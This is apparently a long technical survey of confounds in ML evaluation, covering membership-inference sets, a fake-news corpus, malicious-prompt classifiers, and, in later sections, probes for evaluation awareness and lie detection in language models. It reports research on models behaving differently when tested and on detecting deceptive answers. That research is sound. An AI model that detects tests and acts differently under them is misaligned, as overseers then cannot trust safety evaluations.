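Das and colleagues trace the differences to three causes. One is temporal shift, where members are older than non-members. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and its non-members from those written after the start of 2023. A rule that only checked whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best attack did. The same shift can distort comparisons of a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff.

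Narrowing the gap in time helped less than one might expect. One arXiv set compared all the papers in a training collection, the members, with non-members from March 2023, just after the collection ended. Papers that cited nothing from 2022 or later were almost certainly old, and a rule based on this found 10.6% of members with no false positives. The other arXiv set compared February 2023 with March 2023. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from the template of a conference with a deadline that month. Words that identify members were harder to find than these markers of non-members, and the baseline found 2.7% of members, only slightly better than the 1% expected by chance.

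Another cause is imperfect replication, where researchers try to repeat the original collection procedure but some detail changes. The Gutenberg set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members come from the same period. But Project Gutenberg added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members later. In the meantime, the site changed the notice at the front of each book, including a web link that went from ending in ".htm" to ending in ".html". A baseline that used only the first 1,000 characters identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and one that ignored the formatting and used the text of the books still identified 16.6%.

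Some of the researchers who built the Gutenberg set came to a similar conclusion about it. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) removed the first and last tenth of every book, and a bag-of-words classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. Old spellings such as "mediæval" were more common on one side. They also tested other sets assembled after a model's release, where blind AUCs ranged from 0.60 on abstracts of scientific papers to 0.99 on WikiMIA.

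### Why matching missed the differences in LAION-MI

The remaining cause, distinguishable tails, is the hardest to notice. Two sets of examples can look alike on average even if a few unusual examples reveal which set they came from. LAION-MI shows how this can happen even when researchers work hard to prevent it.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, wanted to test such attacks on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the LAION collection. They took members from its training data and non-members from a sister collection whose captions had been machine-translated into English. After they discarded about 75% of the non-members as possible duplicates of training images, a logistic regression could still separate the two sets of captions with 90% accuracy.

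To remove this difference, the researchers trained a series of classifiers to tell members from non-members using vectors that represent each caption's meaning, and kept only the members that every classifier mistook for non-members. They checked the match by comparing the distributions of these vectors, plotting them in two dimensions and testing whether a classifier could still separate the two groups.

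All three checks mainly detect differences that affect many captions. Das and colleagues looked at individual characters. A non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space, appeared in 0.30% of members and in practically no non-members, because the translation program couldn't produce one. Two Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones were also more common among members. Such a character probably has little effect on a vector that summarises meaning. Perfect use of the non-breaking space would raise a classifier's accuracy only from 50% to 50.15%. But the greedy search could combine many rare clues, and using runs of up to five characters, it identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

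### What newer evaluations do

The most direct remedy is to split the data at random before training. Das and colleagues recommend models trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test set, or on random samples from a larger pool. If the developers filtered the training sample, researchers have to apply the same filter to the non-members.

Filtering data after a random split can make members and non-members distinguishable. Meeus and colleagues found blind AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of the Pile. The MIMIR evaluation set starts from the same split but removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. On GitHub code, the blind AUC rose to 0.68 with a mild filter and 0.86 with a strict one, because so much code is copied that the remaining non-members were mostly unusual. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before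 splitting it.

Using the order of the training data avoids this problem. Some developers publish copies of a model saved during training, along with the shuffled order of its training data. For each copy, the texts used before it was saved are members and those used afterwards are non-members. For Pythia, a family of open language models, four blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance.

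This supports the suspicion that temporal and other shifts produced much of the earlier success. However, Wang and colleagues cite another kind of attack that does succeed on language models, so the result doesn't show that models keep no trace of individual texts. That attack requires training many reference models, and they didn't have the resources to include it.

Researchers can also match the two groups. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) chose members from the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, to resemble the non-members in vocabulary and, where the data allowed, in date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on all nine kinds of text. The best attacks averaged 0.68, so some signal of membership remained, and it was strongest for purpose-built sets of mathematics problems.

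Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones to see how a shift affects the attacks. The AUC of one attack changed by 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the same shift raised the AUC by 0.29 for an attack based on perplexity and lowered it by 0.31 for one that also uses the text's compressibility. A flawed evaluation set can therefore make an attack look better or worse, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

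Flawed sets remain in use, partly for lack of alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) says that WikiMIA-24, an updated WikiMIA, probably has the same temporal shift, but uses it because few other sets work for OpenAI's closed models. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports a blind AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, against 0.998 for the best attack. On four image sets, blind baselines using simple features such as texture reached an AUC of at least 0.986. WikiMIA-hard, a newer text set, showed less bias, with a blind AUC of 0.577 against 0.640 for the best attack.

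When members and non-members can't be made alike, researchers can measure the difference with a blind reference model. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) asked whether a whole table of data had been part of a model's training set. They ran their procedure on the suspect model and on TabPFN-2.5, which had trained on none of the tables. Any success on TabPFN-2.5 must come from differences between the tables.

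| Model under test | AUC | AUC with blind reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 |

Without the reference, a reader might have taken the AUC of 0.542 for Real-TabPFN-2.5 as a weak sign of which tables it trained on. The large difference for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is good evidence that this model reveals which tables it trained on. The exact size of that difference is less certain, because subtraction assumes that both models respond equally to differences between the tables. TabPFN-2.5 trained on synthetic tables and SAP-RPT-1-OSS on real ones, so they may respond differently even to tables that neither trained on. A reference with the same design as SAP-RPT-1-OSS, trained on other real tables, would be a stricter control.

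### From hypothesis-only baselines to a fake-news corpus

This kind of baseline predates the disputes about membership. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, it did significantly better than always choosing the most common label, because word choice and grammar revealed some of the labels. For instance, if annotators often write "not" when they have to invent a contradiction, a classifier can guess the label from that word. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model in a method for reducing such effects.

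Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied the same reasoning to a popular corpus for detecting fake news. The corpus pairs 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only the "subject" column, and none of the article, had an F1 score of 1.000, because the genuine articles all carry one of two subject labels and the fake ones carry six others.

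This is the same kind of fault as the image widths in the retinal photographs. Verma deleted the column and looked for leaks in the article text, which is all a text classifier normally reads. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. With a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered a linear classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981.

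The remaining signal was spread across the writing style. Genuine articles used agency conventions such as "said" and the day of the week, while fake ones used words from web pages, such as "video" and "getty" (a picture agency). After Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words, F1 was still 0.926. Training on only 543 articles gave 0.933. Judging whether a report is true usually requires outside evidence, so a classifier that counts words is close to a blind baseline, and its success is a reason to doubt the benchmark.

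DistilBERT, a larger, pretrained language model, did not avoid the problem. It reached an F1 of 0.999 on a random split, but when Verma tested on subjects absent from the training data, its average precision fell from 1.000 to 0.871, while the best linear classifier's fell from 0.9995 to 0.948. Verma also trained models on the whole corpus and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by PolitiFact. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the corpus's articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

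Verma recommends that users of this corpus report a metadata-only baseline, the result of training on 1% to 2% of the training data, and the share of duplicated test articles. The linear experiments took about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor. A good result from very little data is the most ambiguous of the three, because some tasks are easy even when the data has no hidden bias.

### A leak in the output of an agent's tools

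Language models increasingly work as agents that call other programs and read the results, which can introduce a shortcut into the input. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind to a given peptide, a short fragment of protein. The model received the biological sequences and reports from five tools on topics such as chemical properties, similar known receptors and structural stability. The test peptides came from different groups than the training peptides, which looked like a strict test. The model had an AUC of 0.814, against 0.493 for a model trained without the reports, so the model with the reports seemed to have learned to use the biological evidence.

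Liu and colleagues then trained simple text classifiers on each tool's report separately. Performance was near chance for three of the tools and slightly above chance for the fifth, but the third tool's report gave an AUC of 0.637. The useful information was in a file name that the tool printed, which contained the protein structure's identifier. These identifiers were linked to the label, like the patient numbers in CMMD, and a lookup table using only their first two digits reached an AUC of 0.697.

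To find out whether the language model relied on the identifiers, the researchers replaced each one with a placeholder and retested the same trained model. Its AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.497, but was 0.815 when they replaced the peptide sequences instead. The second result is also suspicious, since a model judging whether a receptor binds to a peptide should have done worse without the peptide's sequence. Removing the identifiers could have disturbed the model in other ways, and the study covers one dataset and one small model, but a fall to chance is hard to explain unless the model depended on the identifiers. This test requires a trained task model, but the text classifiers don't, so an auditor could have used them to find the leak before training the task model.

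### When the baseline finds nothing

An auditor who had tested only the five reports joined together would have missed the clue, because the same kind of classifier had an AUC of 0.488 on them. Starting with the third report and adding the others one at a time lowered the AUC from 0.637 to 0.605, 0.528, 0.496 and finally 0.488, and adding text unrelated to the label had a similar effect. The clue was still there, but the classifier could not pick it out from thousands of irrelevant features, although the language model found it in the full input. A blind baseline that fails therefore shows only that that baseline found nothing, so it makes sense to test each part of the input separately as well as the whole.

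Emelyanov and colleagues tested the images in LAION-MI with the features that had worked so well on other image sets, and found 1.11% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is practically chance. They describe the set as mostly unaffected by distribution shift, but the character search had already found 8.9% of members from the captions.

As with other source classifiers, too little data can hide a difference between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,000 of each, which gave a standard error of about 0.013, so a measured AUC of 0.505 is compatible with a true value of 0.53. Some parts of OLMo-Detect have far fewer texts, and the smallest has only 113 on each side. Its bag-of-words check also examines vocabulary, one of the properties that Shi and colleagues had used to match the groups. The check could miss differences in word order or punctuation,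 as well as a few rare clues like those that distinguished the groups in LAION-MI.

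## Holding out whole sources and crossing source with label

Source classifiers and blind baselines can expose a shortcut, but a developer needs a different design to measure how well a model does the task without it. In held-out-source evaluation, also called leave-one-dataset-out, the developer trains the task model on all sources but one and tests it on the one left out. In a crossed design, every label occurs with every source or format, so that neither predicts the other. Both designs need a fitted model to produce a score, but an auditor can check beforehand whether a dataset can support them by drawing up its source-by-label table.

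### What each design needs from the data

Held-out-source evaluation requires the number of examples of each label from each source. In the two-hospital example, a model trained only on hospital A's images can't learn that B's markers go with healthy patients, because those markers aren't in its training data. Testing it on B therefore removes that shortcut, but the label mix still affects the score. Because 90% of A's patients are ill, the model overestimates the odds of disease at B by a factor of 81, however well it detects disease in the lungs. This doesn't lower its AUC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks B's patients, but accuracy at the usual threshold could be very poor.

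The F1 score also depends on the label mix. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) describes leave-one-dataset-out tests of software that recognises facial muscle movements. The movement that raises the lip corners had a frequency of 56.2% in one dataset and 14.2% in another. A rule that always predicted "present" would have an F1 of 0.72 on the first and 0.25 on the second.

A source with only one label is a poor test set. AUC can't be computed on it, because there are no pairs of diseased and healthy patients to rank. Accuracy can mislead too, since a model that classifies every unfamiliar image as diseased scores 100% on a source of diseased patients and 0% on a source of healthy ones.

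Such a source is also a problem in training. Suppose a model predicts the log-odds of disease as

log-odds = α + βT + γ_S

where T is the evidence in the lungs, β is the weight the model gives it, and γ_S is an adjustment that the model can make if it recognises the source. If every patient at a hospital is ill, a large enough γ for that hospital gives the right answer for all of them, whatever the value of β. Those patients therefore reveal nothing about β. At a hospital with both labels, no single adjustment fits everyone, so the model has to use T. If every source has only one label, the data can't determine β at all, and more patients from the same sources won't help.

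A crossed design needs examples in every cell of the table, preferably in equal numbers. For the two hospitals, taking 100 images from each of the four cells would make a small dataset in which hospital and disease are unrelated. If the suspected shortcut is a format, such as multiple choice, the label has to be crossed with the format instead. An empty cell is a more serious problem than a small one because selecting or reweighting existing examples can't fill it.

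### Malicious-prompt classifiers on unseen datasets

Companies that run language models use classifiers to catch malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email that the model will read. Developers often train and test these classifiers on pooled public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them for testing. Of the 17 that remained, six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and six contained both.

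The label counts show that a prompt's dataset strongly predicts its label. Guessing each dataset's more common label would be right for about 90% of the prompts, and ranking prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97. A model could also learn to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A source classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time using features extracted from a language model's representations, and 89.1% of the time using the representations themselves.

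Fomin's main task model was a logistic regression on the representations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which spreads every dataset across training and test data. The AUC was 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and pooled the predictions. With three other language models, the AUC was also above 0.99 in cross-validation and fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points when Fomin held out whole datasets.

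Part of this fall may come from pooling the predictions of 17 classifiers. Each had different training data, and the best threshold varied widely between them. A malicious prompt scored by one classifier can rank below a benign prompt scored by another, even if both classifiers rank their own prompts well. The five classifiers in cross-validation are much more alike, so pooling lowers the cross-validation score less.

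Results for single datasets avoid this problem, although they depend on a fixed threshold. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
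| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the small differences for SafeGuard and Deepset mean little, but the differences for the other four datasets are too large to dismiss.

Accuracy can depend heavily on which dataset is left out, and an average doesn't show this. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but held-out accuracy was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and found that the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. Only seven of the 29 datasets had both labels, so AUC could not be computed separately for each of the other 22.

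The gap still averaged 12.5 points on datasets with both labels, excluding one that was 95% malicious. Single-label test sets therefore can't explain the whole gap, but single-label training sets still might. The classifiers had trained on single-label datasets and could have applied what they learned about those sources to the mixed ones. Training only on mixed datasets would help test this explanation. The datasets may also define "malicious" differently, which would be concept shift. For example, one lists political bias as an attack type, which a classifier trained on the others could not learn.

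### Coefficient retention and seven attempted corrections

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a long list of mostly inactive features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A linear classifier on this list gives each feature j a weight w_j. If w_j^(−i) is the weight after retraining without dataset i, the coefficient retention is

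r_j = minimum over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8, which falls to 0.1 without the Enron emails. Its retention is then at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, because retention is based on the dataset whose removal reduces the weight most. A retention near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend on any single dataset, and a negative one means that removing some dataset reverses the feature's effect.

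Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. Eight of them were active about equally often in malicious and benign prompts. The other six were active clearly more often in malicious prompts, so a simple comparison of the two classes would not have flagged them. The number of shortcuts rises with the threshold, from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

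A valid feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks through an agent's tools, a feature that detects such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between two features that carry the same information. When Fomin deleted the 14 features, the pooled AUC changed by only 0.1 points, probably because other features supplied the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

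Fomin also tried seven standard corrections, six on Llama and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Correction | Change in average held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training the representation to make the dataset hard to identify | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
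| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Average held-out accuracy on Llama was 81.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Fomin did not try every setting, and better tuning might help some of these methods.

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one dataset of email attacks by 21.4 points and lowered it on a dataset of tool attacks by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by 0.02 points. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about malice partly overlap in the representation. Some overlap is to be expected in this collection because most of the datasets have only one label. A classifier trained to name the dataset therefore gains from recognising malicious prompts, just as networks could predict the "invisible artifact" in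 skin images by recognising cancer. Removing the information that identifies the dataset then also removes some of the information needed to detect attacks.

### Holding out one label from one source

If a label occurs in only one source, holding out that source removes the label from the training data. In *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, Lee and Benes (2026) faced this problem with a benchmark for recognising tree species from laser scans. The benchmark pools 25 sources, and 18 of its 33 species occur in only one of them. One source consists of 1,958 trees of a single species. Their model classified 99.95% of these trees correctly in cross-validation, but it could have done so by recognising the source.

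They therefore held out combinations of source and species. To test a source's pines, they removed those pines from the training data but kept pines from other sources. They scored a species only if at least 50 training trees remained that had been scanned with the same type of equipment, which left 5,566 trees of eight species. Accuracy averaged across species fell from 82% with a random split to 36%. Accuracy over all trees fell from 95% to 60%, but this mostly reflects Scots pine and Norway spruce, which make up 90% of the trees and lost less accuracy than most other species.

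A smaller training set does not explain the fall in accuracy. In one of the five folds, accuracy was 45% when Lee and Benes removed whole sources from the training set, but 94% when they removed the same number of trees of each species and scanner type at random.

However, holding out combinations of source and species can exaggerate the problem. If a source's oaks stay in the training data and its pines don't, the model can learn that trees from this source are not pines. Removing the whole source avoids this. Doing so reduced the loss from 42 to 37 points, so most of the loss had another cause. Neither method can test the 18 species that have only one source. Lee and Benes recommend collecting every species from at least two sources.

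### Hospitals, drive models and loan vintages

In operational logs, such as hourly intensive-care records or daily hard-drive readings, a model can recognise the individual patient or drive as well as the hospital or drive model. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured how well individuals could be recognised before fitting any model to predict an event. A classifier received two records and judged whether they belonged to the same patient. Its AUC on intensive-care records was 0.916. Filling each gap with the patient's last measured value, a common step in preparing such data, raised the AUC to 0.993 because the same numbers then recur from hour to hour.

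The filled-in records also made a sepsis model look better than it was. Filling the gaps raised the AUC by 0.163 when each test patient's hours were split between training and test data, but by only 0.046 when Hendel held out whole patients.

Hendel then held out cohorts, which were hospitals, drive models and loan vintages (loans made in the same period). Each comparison used two training sets with the same number of examples of each label, and neither contained the patients, drives or loans used for testing. One set included others from the same hospital, drive model or vintage, and the other included none.

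| Held-out cohort | Gain in AUC from training on the same cohort | Range over 200 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (gaps left unfilled) | 0.076 | 0.053 to 0.099 |
| Drive model | 0.105 | 0.037 to 0.219 |
| Loan vintage | 0.070 | −0.006 to 0.216 |

These gains aren't necessarily due to shortcuts. A hospital that will use a model on its own future patients can benefit from what the model has learned about local treatment and record-keeping. The score without the gain is the relevant one for a hospital that supplied no training data. For drives, removing the columns that count hours of use and data written cut the gain by more than half, to 0.048. The loan result is inconclusive because its range includes zero. Vintage also nearly coincides with calendar time, so holding out a vintage holds out a period as well.

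Splitting by date is no substitute for holding out whole sources. When Hendel placed the cut four-fifths of the way through the records, 95% of drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides.

### Crossing purpose with format in tests of evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a language model behaves differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness means that a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers often look for it with a linear probe trained to separate benchmark questions from users' chatbot messages. But benchmark questions tend to follow a rigid template, such as multiple choice, and chat messages don't. A probe that detects a prompt's purpose would therefore give the same answers on these data as one that detects its format.

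*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) added the two missing combinations. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation. The standard probe was trained only on the first and last rows, and the other on all four.

| Purpose | Format | Origin of the prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | Three question benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
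| Evaluation | Casual | First turns of dialogues from a reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | Chat messages rewritten by a language model | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Deployment | Casual | Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format in all four rows. Length is an unlikely explanation, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of the prompts in the probe's two training sets. Formal language is also an unlikely explanation, since the probe classified almost none of the chat messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark template.

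The success of the other probe is harder to interpret. Each row has its own origin, and the probe's test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so it could have learned to recognise the four groups of prompts. A linear classifier can give four tight clusters any combination of labels if their centres don't all lie in one plane, and these representations have 4,096 dimensions. A useful control would be to train a probe to separate the first and last rows from the middle two, which is a meaningless grouping. If that also worked, success on the real grouping would be weak evidence that the model represents evaluation. Testing the probe on new prompts of each kind from other sources would be a stricter check.

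The casual evaluation prompts are also a doubtful stand-in. Each is the first turn of a dialogue without the question that followed, so it contains little to mark it as a test, and Devbunova calls it an approximation. All the results come from one language model.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models' own judgements of Devbunova's prompts, so they didn't need to fit a probe to the four groups. The best model had an AUC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. It correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but misclassified nearly all the deployment prompts in that format. The doubtful casual prompts may have lowered the AUCs, but they can't explain the errors on prompts in benchmark format.

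Source and label need to be crossed in the test data as well as in the training data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described the other party as a real user or an AI evaluator, so format was not part of the training contrast. They then tested the probe on real chat messages and benchmark questions, where format and purpose again coincide. Its AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, but the test can't show whether it detected format or purpose.

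Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, partly crossed the task given to a model with its environment. They took records of their own institute's use of a coding agent and ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment. Given one record of each kind, most of the models they tested picked out the simulation less often than chance, and the best did so 62% of the time. The models found it easier to distinguish real use from simulated tasks that offered an opportunity for sabotage. Since the simulated environment was the same, the tasks probably made these records easier to recognize. The fourth combination, sabotage-type tasks in real use, was missing, so the researchers can't check whether the simulation is also less realistic for such tasks than for ordinary ones.

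### What accompanies truth in lie-detection data

A lie-detection probe uses a language model's representations to predict whether its answer is truthful. In most training data, true answers are also the ones a model trained to be honest is more likely to produce, and they usually comply with the model's instructions. If the training data contain no exceptions, a probe can learn likelihood or compliance instead of truth and still make no errors on that data.

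In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight published probes, which differed mainly in the composition of their training data. The researchers collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters with mistaken beliefs, such as a medieval physician, so the instruction to play a character predicted the label perfectly. To remove that clue, they placed both answers to each question under the same character instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUC then fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, while two others lost less than 0.02.

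This change removed one link and reversed two others. Under a character's instruction, the false answer is both more likely and compliant. A probe that follows likelihood or compliance would therefore produce an AUC well below 0.5.

Testing a probe only on a dataset with a reversed link can make it look better than it is, because such a dataset is not a crossed design. One of the eight probes scored 0.956 on a test set in which truth and compliance were opposed, but 0.196 on the original answers. A probe that detects truth has to do well in both cases, so the test data need examples where truth and compliance agree and examples where they are opposed.

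The researchers also trained a probe on simple facts, including examples where the correct answer went against the instruction. Its AUC was 0.980 on the original answers and 0.976 under the shared instruction. An earlier probe with similar training data but no such examples scored 0.899 and 0.885, so the composition of the data probably accounts for much of the improvement. Other confounders are likely to remain. On another language model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes was almost perfect on the researchers' three confounder tests, yet its AUC under the shared instruction was 0.171.

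Adding one missing combination can reveal a fault. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on honest text with surface features that often accompany deception, and found false positives.

### Few sources, related sources and rewritten text

Held-out-source evaluation gives one result per source, so having thousands of examples doesn't make up for having few sources. If accuracy varies between sources with a standard deviation of 0.27, as in *Latent Undertow*, the average over 29 sources has a standard error of about 0.05. With three sources it is about 0.16, which is too large to detect most of the gaps described here. Hendel's intensive-care data come from only two hospital systems. The range for the hospital result is narrow because it comes from repeatedly sampling patients within those two systems, and the result for a third could fall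 well outside it.

Sources with different names may also have a common origin. Hendel repeated part of the intensive-care analysis on a second dataset, but one of the two hospital systems in the first dataset had also supplied the second. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, and all of these copies were benign. Holding out one benign dataset therefore left some of its prompts in the training data.

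Holding out one source at a time underestimates the loss on new data when sources are related, even if they share no copies. Fomin measured 71.1% accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench when holding them out one at a time, but 44.6% when holding them out together. An auditor can look for related sources by checking which ones a source classifier confuses, and then hold out the whole group. Lee and Benes also tested a tree benchmark collected by a single national programme. Holding out whole forests lowered performance by about 9 points on that benchmark, compared with 35 on the pooled one. The 9-point loss may be right for new forests scanned by the same programme, but it is probably too optimistic for other equipment.

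Sources can also differ in several ways at once. Each source in the pooled tree benchmark used only one type of scanner. After Lee and Benes removed one airborne source, the training data still had 1,647 beech trees, but none scanned from the air. Accuracy on the removed beeches fell from 90% to 7%. The test can't separate the effect of a new source from that of a new scanner type.

Crossed designs often rely on rewriting to fill an empty cell, and rewriting leaves traces in the text. In Devbunova's data, the language model that turned chat messages into benchmark questions sometimes filled in an answer. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of these rewrites as evaluation, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The added answers had therefore hidden part of the effect under study. Even the cleaned rewrites may share a recognisable style, and only one of the four cells contained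 them. Passing all four cells through the same language model, including those already in the right format, would make its style less useful for telling the cells apart. A source classifier could then be used to check whether the cell of converted chat messages still stands out.

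## Comparing scores from benchmarks with different composition

A benchmark score is an average over the items that the benchmark happens to contain, so composition affects the score even when there is no shortcut. Suppose Model 1 answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy, it scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. On a benchmark where only 40% are easy, the same model scores 66%. Model 2 is five points better on both kinds of question:

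| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Benchmark with 80% easy | Benchmark with 40% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 50% | 82% | 66% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 55% | 87% | 71% |

If one developer reports Model 1's score on the easier benchmark (82%) and another reports Model 2's score on the harder one (71%), readers conclude that Model 1 is better when it is actually worse.

### Standardising scores to a common mix

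The remedy is to compare the models on the same mix of items. Epidemiologists do this when they compare death rates in a town of young people and a town of old people. An analyst divides the items into strata, such as easy and hard, measures each model's accuracy a_k in each stratum k, and averages these accuracies with the same weights w_k for every model:

standardised score = Σ w_k a_k, where the weights add up to 1

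With equal weights, Model 1 scores 70% and Model 2 scores 75%. Model 2 keeps its five-point lead under any other mix, provided the same mix is applied to both models. The choice of mix matters more when one model is better on easy questions and the other on hard ones, because it can change which model ranks higher. A Model 3 with 98% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones would beat Model 1 only if more than about 56% of the questions were easy. For such a pair, the analyst should report the score in each stratum and choose weights that match the intended use.

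The analyst should choose the strata before seeing any scores, because otherwise they could try several groupings and keep the one that favours a particular model. The strata also shouldn't depend on how the tested models perform. If "hard" meant "Model 1 got it wrong", Model 1 would score 0% on hard questions by definition.

Difficulty therefore has to be measured another way. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) takes 83 programming problems from seven contests, ranks each contest's problems by the share of human teams that solved them, and divides each contest into an easy, a middle and a hard third. These strata are useful for comparing models within a contest, but they can't correct for one contest being harder than another, because every contest has about a third of its problems in each stratum. That correction would require a measure of difficulty on a common scale. *Where Induction Runs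 Out* (2026) computes one for number sequences from the order and degree of the equation that generates each sequence, so the measure stays the same even if a model has seen the sequence before.

Standardisation also requires overlap, meaning that each benchmark must contain items from every stratum with a positive weight. A benchmark with no hard questions can't be used to estimate how a model would do on them, and one with very few gives an unreliable estimate. If Model 1 takes a test of 980 easy questions and 20 hard ones, its raw score has a standard error of about 1 point. Standardising the score to an equal mix raises the standard error to about 5.6 points, because half of the score then depends on 20 questions.

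### The accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2

Even a sensible choice of strata can fail if the analyst measures them with error. In the best-known example, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet, a photo collection, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set.

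Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers scored lower on the new test set because its images were slightly harder. If years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the old test set, the newest ones should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one.

They had tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows what its label says. They showed each candidate photo to about ten annotators, then sampled photos to reproduce the original set's distribution. If 40% of the original goldfish photos had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish photos came from that range.

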